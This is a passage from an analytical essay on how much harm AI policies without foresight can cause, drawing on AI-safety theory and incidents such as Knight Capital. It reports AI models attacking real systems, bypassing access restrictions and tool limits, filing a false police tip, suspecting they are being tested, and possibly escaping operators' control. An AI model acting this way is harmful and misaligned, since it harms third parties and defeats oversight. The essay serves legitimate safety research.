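| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it expected to fail. A model that holds back for this reason is looking ahead, and it could become more dangerous if attacks became easier.

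The low rates for the newer Claude models may not reflect better values either, since those models suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its rate is weaker evidence of how it would behave on the real internet. All these explanations also rely on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out what determined their actions.

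### A false tip to the police

A stored response is a more plausible explanation for the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers had not intended. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

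Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 also submitted a false tip to the police. Its assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and one page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the killer.

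The instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Anthropic's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

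A model could produce this tip by recognizing a form and filling it in with plausible text. That is a reasonable way to demonstrate a task on most forms, but on this one it meant giving false information to a murder inquiry. A plan to mislead the police would also explain the text, but the assignment contains no evidence of that aim, and the model had no apparent use for the tip's effects.

Some forms of planning are harder to rule out. Haiku 4.5 might have compared several possible tasks and picked this one because it was easy to complete, without considering what the police would do with the tip. To test this, researchers could rebuild the page in a simulation and vary only what happens to submissions. One version of the page might state that the form is a demonstration and deletes everything, and another that detectives follow up every message the same day. A model that foresaw the effects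 and cared about them would submit far fewer tips in the second version. If the rate stayed the same, researchers could ask the model what effects a tip would have, to find out whether it lacked this knowledge or failed to use it.

Finding ways around paywalls and tool limits looks more like planning, because the model faced an obstacle and chose an action that got past it. But a model that had encountered many such limits in training might have learned the workaround as a habit.

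### Training that reaches beyond the test

If a model can say that an act is wrong and do it anyway, more practice at judging that act may not help much elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models directly on situations similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. The models scored better on that test but did no better in separate audits of their behaviour.

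Less direct training generalized further. In one experiment, training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its rate of misbehaviour to almost zero on a test where the model itself had to choose what to do in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

Direct practice failed, as one would expect if the model had learned to "behave well in situations that look like this". Within the test, that rule produces the same behavior as a general concern about harm. The advice-giving result is harder to explain as a rule about a type of situation, because the model moved from adviser to participant. The model may have learned reasons that it can apply for itself, or training may have strengthened a conscientious persona, which would be the benign counterpart of what happened with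 bad car advice.

Neither explanation requires the model to become better at predicting consequences. Mythos 5 could already predict them when asked, so better prediction was not the obvious fix. Anthropic reports that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation not used in training, though the company found no single root cause for the behaviour.

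Khursheed and colleagues found that their character training worked mainly on tasks similar to those used in the training, which is a reason for some caution about this kind of remedy. The two teams used different models and training materials, and either difference may explain the disagreement.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

So far, we have treated a short answer with no written reasoning as a likely case of acting without foresight. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

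Researchers found that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the model didn't look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The planned word influenced the words before it, without any chain of thought.

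These edits resemble those in the Sokoban networks, and they show that the model represented how its line would end and acted on that representation. They don't fully establish planning by the stricter criterion, which requires the model to choose "rabbit" by comparing the outcomes of the alternatives. It might instead have recalled two good rhymes and used the stronger one.

Planning a rhyme a few words ahead is also very different from planning an attack that takes hours. For tasks that long, current models can use their chains of thought, where Mythos 5 wrote about which routes into the target were open and which were closed. Someone who thinks serious danger requires planning can reasonably point out that the most capable models now plan routinely. A language model that never looks ahead may be an increasingly unrealistic concern.

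But a model's ability to plan doesn't determine what it plans about. The table separates using foresight to carry out an act from using it to avoid harm.

| Case | Did foresight help carry out the act? | Did foreseen harm restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher's unnecessary question | Probably not | There was no harm to foresee |
| Malicious answers after narrow fine-tuning | Not needed, though not ruled out | Apparently not |
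| False police tip | Unknown; a habit of filling in forms would be enough | Apparently not |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | Probably, in choosing how to attack | Little, though signs that the attack was unauthorized did |
| Mythos 5's attacks | Yes, in getting around obstacles | Rarely; unambiguous evidence worked in one case, and a direct prohibition usually worked in the other |

The two hacking cases are the most serious, and they are also the cases in which foresight contributed most to the harmful act. This supports Hubinger's view that serious risk requires something like search. However, the hacking models also had tools, internet access and, in Anthropic's incidents, 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas Gopher could only print text. A fair comparison would give a model the same tools in tasks it could complete by habit and in tasks that required looking ahead, then measure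 the harm in each.

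## Are the harms bounded in ways a planner's would not be?

In the hacking incidents, foresight helped the models get past obstacles, so one might expect a policy without foresight to do only limited damage. There are at least four reasons to think so. Such a policy can only recombine responses that training shaped, and it does not devise ways to resist correction. It eventually loses its competence as conditions become less familiar. Its failures also show up in testing, because it does not hide them.

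Langosco and colleagues write that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states", whereas a capability failure risks only accidents. In support, they cite a mathematical result about objectives that leave something out.

### Where "arbitrarily bad" comes from

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents the world as a list of quantities that people care about. A robot's proxy objective includes only some of them. All the quantities compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

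Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and each of the four has a floor of 0.

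| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If any such quantity were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little more to raise the proxy further.

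How bad the final state is depends on how low the quantities can fall. In this example, total utility never drops below 14.1. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if at least one missing quantity can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable.

The theorem treats the robot as a black box, so it holds whatever method the robot uses, even one that involves no planning. It would cover a recommendation system that shifted its rankings every night towards whatever had earned more clicks, without forecasting anything.

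However, the theorem assumes that the robot keeps raising the proxy as far as it will go. Frozen policies often stop well before that. The CoinRun agent reached the wall and kept jumping against it, and Barnett's lander would sit in its crater. Neither has a response that would use up the rest of the world to raise its proxy. So Langosco and colleagues are right that skilled pursuit of a wrong goal can lead to very bad states, but the theorem they cite guarantees this only for systems that keep raising the proxy.

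The guarantee of harm also disappears if people can switch the robot off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can benefit from a robot with an incomplete objective if they update that objective at regular intervals. This works only if the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closer to the view that only very capable systems are dangerous. Its agent knows its environment and picks the best policy for a flawed objective that judges only outcomes. The paper proves that under certain conditions this leads to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent one maximizing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world.

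The safe baseline in the proof is an "uninformed" policy, which contains no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. A trained heuristic policy contains plenty of both, so it lies somewhere between the robot on the floor and the superintelligent one, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

### Old responses with new effects

The lander will never break into mission control's computers, because it learned only three ways to fire its thrusters. A planner with the same goal might consider any action its world model can represent. This difference is the best argument that a policy can do only bounded harm if all it does is recombine trained responses.

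Training can shape responses that nobody demonstrated or wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained three agents with model-free methods on flawed rewards. A car that earned reward for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. A hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. A language model's trained responses cover a far wider range, since people have written about most of the harmful things people do.

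Even an ordinary response can have new effects in a new setting. Filling in a form is usually harmless, but in one case it produced a false tip in a murder inquiry. So a heuristic policy is limited in the kinds of action it can take, but not in the size of their effects.

### A bound for policies that stay close to a reference

Staying close to familiar behaviour does limit harm if "close" is defined strictly enough. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a kind of agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top few per cent of the distribution.

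A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as the reference does. In general, let r(a) be the probability that the reference takes course of action a, π(a) the probability that the policy takes it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. If π(a) is at most c × r(a) for every a, then

Σ π(a) h(a) ≤ Σ c r(a) h(a) = c × Σ r(a) h(a).

The policy's expected harm is therefore at most c times the reference's.

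Suppose a careful person doing some task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If c = 100, the policy can be at most 100 times as likely to cause one, or one in 10,000 per task. Over a million tasks, the person would cause one disaster on average and the policy up to 100. The bound is therefore useful for a system that does a few hundred tasks, but much less useful for one that runs in thousands of copies.

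The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses actions. A quantilizer that ranks actions by forecasting their results is a planner, and the bound still applies to it. The harm is limited because the quantilizer stays close to the reference, which a heuristic policy may not do.

The bound applies to whole courses of action. If it holds only for each step, it weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. A policy that at most doubles the probability of each step could make a particular sequence of 20 steps about a million times as likely (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to problems with many steps, but assumes that the costs are independent.

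The formula also depends on the assumption that h is never negative. Ordinary behaviour may prevent disasters without anyone noticing, as a night guard's rounds might. A policy that skipped the rounds could then do more damage than the formula allows. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the reference keeps a guarantee.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning has no such bound

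Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't keep the ratio π(a)/r(a) below a fixed number, because it rewards any action that scores well, including actions the reference almost never takes. If a policy gives any probability to an action the reference never takes, Carey's version of Taylor's theorem puts no limit on the possible loss.

PPO's limit on each update (a fifth in the CoinRun experiments) doesn't bound the total change over training, because each limit is relative to the policy left by the previous update. Raising a probability by a fifth 76 times multiplies it by about a million, so an action that began as a one-in-a-million choice could become nearly certain.

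Developers often penalize a new policy for straying from a trusted one. They usually measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/r(a)) over the new policy's own choices, where π(a) and r(a) are the probabilities that the new and trusted policies assign to action a. This average can stay small even when the ratio for one action is enormous. Suppose the trusted policy takes a disastrous action once in a million tasks and the new one takes it once in a hundred, while the relative probabilities of all other actions stay the same. The risk is 10,000 times higher, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

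Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can still help, depending on how often the reward is wildly wrong. If very large errors are rare enough, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is weakened. If large errors are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from. The reward models they measured seemed to have large errors rarely enough, but they warn that future ones may not.

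Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, are more pessimistic about advanced agents. They prove that the penalty for departing from a trusted policy becomes unreliable when that policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. They acknowledge that the systems of the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent maximizing a mixture of reward and closeness to the trusted policy tends to settle on one fixed action, which could do hidden harm of any size.

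In Carey's three environments, quantilizers did better by the designers' real standard than agents trained by reinforcement learning. But only the one in the hopping task substantially outperformed plain imitation. The others did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the safer method's added complexity brought little benefit.

### Resisting correction without a scheme

A heuristic policy can't predict what it would lose by being switched off, so it seems easier to correct than a planner. The best counterexample is an agent that learned, through repeated interruptions, to press a button in a warehouse.

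*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general reason for concern. Suppose Pac-Man can die at once, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. An agent that picks the most valuable outcome dies in two cases and survives in four, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

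Let θ stand for the settings of a decision-making procedure, such as the value it assigns to each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from outcome A to outcome B if every θ that makes A more likely than B can be rearranged in n ways that make B more likely than A, with no two settings leading to the same rearrangement. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. For Pac-Man, A is death, B is survival and n is 2.

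The theorem covers many procedures that don't maximize anything. An agent that picks the *least* valuable outcome also survives in four cases out of six. So does one that usually picks a valuable outcome but sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 survives for certain in two cases and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. Even quantilizers show the tendency when they choose from a uniform distribution over outcomes.

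Turner and Tadepalli call avoiding a ghost power-seeking because surviving keeps more options open. In their formal definition, a policy seeks power if it moves to states from which an ideal agent could do well on a wide range of goals. This covers much more than fighting one's operators.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli compare the random version to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. The ability to reach the destination has to come from planning or from experience in training.

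The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* illustrates the second possibility. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so rewards placed outside that room can't affect what it learns. An algorithm that could explore four rooms, with a key in the first and a sword in another, would train a policy that stays in the first room if keys are worth more, and one that leaves if the designers swap the two values. Better exploration therefore makes the training process retargetable, whether or not the resulting policies plan.

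However, the count covers possible settings, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and Tadepalli admit their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over people, and they call their predictions about advanced training speculative. They also consider the tendency less worrying when a procedure is retargetable only over immediate actions, not final outcomes.

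It seems that a heuristic policy won't invent a new way to avoid shutdown, which is an important difference from a planner. But it may already have learned one in training, and people may also fail to stop a policy that doesn't resist. The agents in Tree Gridworld never resisted anyone, but they could still cut down the last tree before anybody intervened.

### How much can a policy do without a world model?

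A result in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to favour the opposite side. The result concerns an agent that people can give many different goals. Each goal is a series of sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then find an engineer", and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

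Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone with access to the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101. An agent that handles longer goals must contain a more accurate model of its world.

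The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a lever might open a door with some unknown probability. A questioner could offer the agent two ways to succeed: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or more than 30. If the agent must commit to one with its first move, a competent agent will choose the likelier one. The questioner then varies the number 30 and sees where the choice flips, which reveals roughly how often the lever works.

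The result holds only for agents that pursue goals over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate effects of its next action need not contain a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment, behave partly at random or are somewhat less general.

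A policy can contain a world model in this sense without planning. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and state would meet the theorem's conditions, so it would contain a world model, just as the tic-tac-toe list contains information about the game.

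Such a table would be impossibly large, though, because the number of goals in the 2026 extension grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A policy small enough to exist would have to compute most of its answers, and planning is an obvious way to do that. This partly supports Hubinger's objection that robust capabilities require search, but other compact methods might also work.

The theorem about world models and the one about retargetable procedures are compatible because they describe different kinds of flexibility. In Turner and Tadepalli's examples from reinforcement learning, the designers change the reward and train a new policy, so each policy can be a specialist that can only do one thing, such as fetch a sword. In Richens and colleagues' setting, one policy must handle every goal people give it. A specialist can therefore learn to keep its options open without a world model,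 but an agent that finds unfamiliar ways to do so for many goals probably needs one.

Harm that depends on a novel sequence of actions working the first time does seem to require a planner. For example, a system might be able to escape its operators' control only through steps that never came up in training, where one visible mistake would lead them to shut it down permanently. It would have no stored response covering the whole sequence, and it couldn't learn one by trial and error because the first such mistake would end its attempts. A planner could instead find mistakes by simulating the steps in its world model. Richens and colleagues remark that an agent would need to learn a world model if it had to solve their tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death. They were discussing how intelligence might arise in nature, and an agent can have a world model without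 planning. Still, it is hard to see how a heuristic policy could complete such a sequence except by luck, or because each step happened to trigger the next practised response.

### When competence runs out

A policy without foresight should become less skilled as its surroundings become less familiar, and its own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar surroundings. Researchers have studied this mathematically for imitators, which learn by copying an expert's action in each situation. In a result of Ross and Bagnell from 2010, the imitator chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, and each step costs at most 1. Its total loss compared with the expert is then at most about

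min(H, εH²).

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the H² factor by assuming that the imitator never recovers from a mistake. If the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. It then loses the reward for all H − t + 1 steps from t to the end of the episode.

For example, suppose the imitator has a one in a thousand chance of erring at each step and never recovers from an error. It loses about 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 75 times as large. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would lose an average of only 0.1 steps on the shorter task and 1 on the longer one.

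*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that nobody can improve the H² factor for plain imitation without further assumptions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow even faster, exponentially with the number of steps, when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do.

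Errors need not compound like this if the policy can recover from them. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes DAgger, a method in which the expert also advises the learner in situations the learner has reached by itself. The loss then grows only in proportion to H. DAgger doesn't help in the worst case, where no action can undo the mistake. Barnett's lander can recover without an expert because it keeps correcting its course.

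Misgeneralization is dangerous because a policy can still get past obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent could still dodge enemies after the coin had moved, because the obstacles looked the same as before. This competence does run out eventually, but not necessarily before the policy does harm.

The compounding bound doesn't cap the damage in practice either. The total loss is at most H only because each step is assumed to add at most 1. A single wrong step at a power station could do more harm than a thousand wrong steps in a video game.

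Knowledge of the world is also weakest for rare events, even in very general agents. With δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, Richens and colleagues' formula allows an error of about 0.00015 for an event whose true probability is one in a million, which is about 150 times that probability. An agent could therefore meet their standard of competence and still contain almost no information about a rare disaster. This limit applies to planners too, since a planner can avoid only the disasters that its model includes.

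### What testing can catch

Unlike a deceptively aligned planner, a heuristic policy doesn't behave well just because people are testing it. If its weights are frozen, engineers can rerun the situation in which it failed and get the same behaviour, apart from any randomness in how it picks actions.

However, the tests have to include the right change. No number of tests with the coin in its usual place would have revealed the CoinRun agent's fault.

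Failures that occur only under rare conditions are also hard to find by testing. If a policy fails in one task out of 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random tests will include no failure. As a rule of thumb, N random tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 failure rate therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

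Testing is still the most dependable of the four limits, because testers can study and fix a failure they can trigger. But the calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions the policy will meet in use. If every crater in the simulator were grey, the lander could pass three million simulated landings and still fail at a crater of another colour.

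## How much damage can such a policy do once it is copied, trusted and given tools?

In Barnett's lander example, the policy steers one spacecraft into a crater. The same three rules would do far more harm if they steered every supply flight to a lunar base. A bound on the harm per task doesn't limit the total harm, which also depends on what each action can affect, how quickly people can intervene and how many copies fail at once.

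Two accidents in automated trading illustrate this. People wrote the trading rules by hand, so the accidents are evidence about the effects of the setting, not about what training produces.

### Four million trades from 212 orders

On August 1, 2012, a fault in the order-routing software of the American broker Knight Capital cost the company more than $460 million. According to an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, the software split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped once they filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

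In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders with the flag reached that server on August 1, they set off Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

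Like Barnett's switch-case agent, the faulty server recognized a marker and ran the matching response, without forecasting prices or losses. It was also partly broken, because it no longer detected when to stop, so it isn't a clear example of a skilled policy pursuing the wrong goal. But the part that still worked caused the damage, since a complete crash would only have left 212 orders unfilled.

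### Authority

The router could commit Knight's money with no effective limit. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have reached $2 million in about a second. Had the limit been enforced, the same faulty code would have done little damage. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under a 2010 rule on controlling the risks of market access (SEC, 2013).

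It should be easier to limit the authority of a heuristic policy than that of a planner. A planner might seek wider permissions because they would help it reach its goal. A heuristic policy has only the authority people give it, unless training happened to reward it for getting more. However, people may reasonably give more authority to a system with a good record, and a misgeneralized policy can have an excellent record until conditions change.

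### Speed

If a fault does a steady amount of harm per action, then

total harm = harm per action × actions per second × seconds until someone stops it.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the fault lasted. Its staff had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent them 97 automatic emails before the market opened, each mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

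Once trading began, Knight tried to correct the fault and made it worse. The company removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. People who have only minutes to diagnose an unfamiliar failure may easily make this kind of mistake.

An automatic brake worked much better in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated together and released their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists the findings, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes them at length.

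A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures tied to the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, outstanding offers to buy had fallen below 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilized and soon began to recover.

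The selling program followed its instructions correctly. Its rule based the speed of selling on trading volume, which makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of willing buyers. That afternoon volume rose while offers to buy disappeared, so the hand-written proxy no longer tracked what it stood for.

Kirilenko and colleagues also studied high-frequency traders, who buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They found that the second-by-second relationship between changes in these traders' holdings and changes in price was the same during the crash as on the three days before, while for slower market makers it changed. So the high-frequency traders seem to have kept the same policy in a very different market. This doesn't show that they caused the crash, or that they never planned.

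### What carries over to learned policies

A learned policy with Knight's permissions could have lost money just as quickly, because the effects of authority and speed don't depend on whether a rule was learned or programmed.

The remedies apply less well to learned policies. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and that retesting in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. With a learned policy, a second technician could confirm that it was on all eight servers but would not discover its goal, and retesting might not reveal the goal either. The two accidents also provide no basis for estimating how often training produces faults of this kind.

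### Ten thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a policy, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. The company should expect 10 failures a day. How bad its worst day will be depends on whether the copies fail separately or together.

| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | 4 to 16 | 0 |
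| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 316 |
| Chance of 30 or more failures in a day | About 1 in 4 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures on a very bad day | About 30 | 10,000 |

If each failure costs $1,000, the average loss is $10,000 a day in both cases. The company can treat this as a running cost if the errors are independent. With a shared error, it loses nothing for almost three years on average and then loses $10 million in a day, which a company with $1 million in reserve would not survive.

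Even a weak connection between copies matters at this scale. If n copies each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is

n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ρ at only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 32.

Identical copies of a policy fail together only when they all meet conditions that trigger the failure. If each of 10,000 landers went to a different site, only those near red craters would go wrong. They would all fail at once if something changed for all of them, such as a new camera that made grey ground look red. A shared failure is hard to miss, and one correction can fix every copy, but this helps only if the first failure isn't already a disaster.

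### Do different models fail together?

One response is to use different models, or to have one model check another. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layers of protection work only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. For example, three safeguards that each miss one dangerous case in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same cases.

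Some evidence suggests that language models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. Models' errors may therefore become more similar as the models improve.

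They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job description. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Not all of the difference is due to error, since 20 perfect judges would also agree with one another and reject the same 75%.

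*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions that had since been settled, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The method produces high correlations even between forecasters who share no misconceptions, so this figure is not strong evidence that the models share any. Each error is a model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half the answers are yes and two forecasters guess around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, independently of each other and of the answers. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

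*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a broader problem. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Both models are right or wrong together 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), rather than the 50% that their overall accuracy of 50% would suggest, just because some questions are harder.

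Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used, and most of the excess correlation disappeared, with some of it becoming slightly negative. But they could not conclude that the models were independent, because difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, and questions in a blind spot that all the models share will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation seemed to vanish, but it returned as they added a wider range of models. Among mostly open-weight models, they found clusters that matched who had built the models, which they take as evidence of some real shared structure.

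For someone using a second model as a safeguard, how often both models fail together matters more than why. If a case is hard for every available model, the second will probably miss it too. The cause does affect the remedy, because switching to a model with a different origin helps only if the shared origin was the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) investigates the theoretical limits on training accurate models whose errors don't coincide. These studies also measure answers to questions, not actions, so they are indirect evidence about whether different agents would do harm at the same moment.

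### Cascades and points of no return

During the flash crash, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. The orders worked as instructed, and the resulting sales pushed prices down further. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

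*Goal Misgeneralization* describes how something similar might happen with learned policies. Its starting point is that many features of the world never vary during training. For example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants, and keep doing so when she would prefer a video call. Other features that stayed fixed might include the absence of a major world war, or cheap clean water in rich countries. The cascade would then go as follows:

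1. One of these features changes.
2. A few AI systems that depended on it fail.
3. Their failures alter the conditions in which other systems work, taking those systems further from their training.
4. Some of those systems fail too, and the process repeats.

A simple calculation shows why the connections between systems matter. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of

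1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

That is 2 failures if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the chain can continue until few vulnerable systems are left. Connecting more systems to each other can raise R even if the policies don't change, and a pause like the one in the E-mini market can lower it.

Shah and colleagues present the cascade as a possibility and don't estimate its probability. If most failures stay local, R could be close to zero. Their argument also doesn't imply that the damage would be permanent, which depends on whether the world has a threshold like the last tree in Tree Gridworld. Share prices had nearly recovered by 3:08 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, but a power grid or a food supply might take much longer to restore, and any deaths in the meantime would be irreversible.

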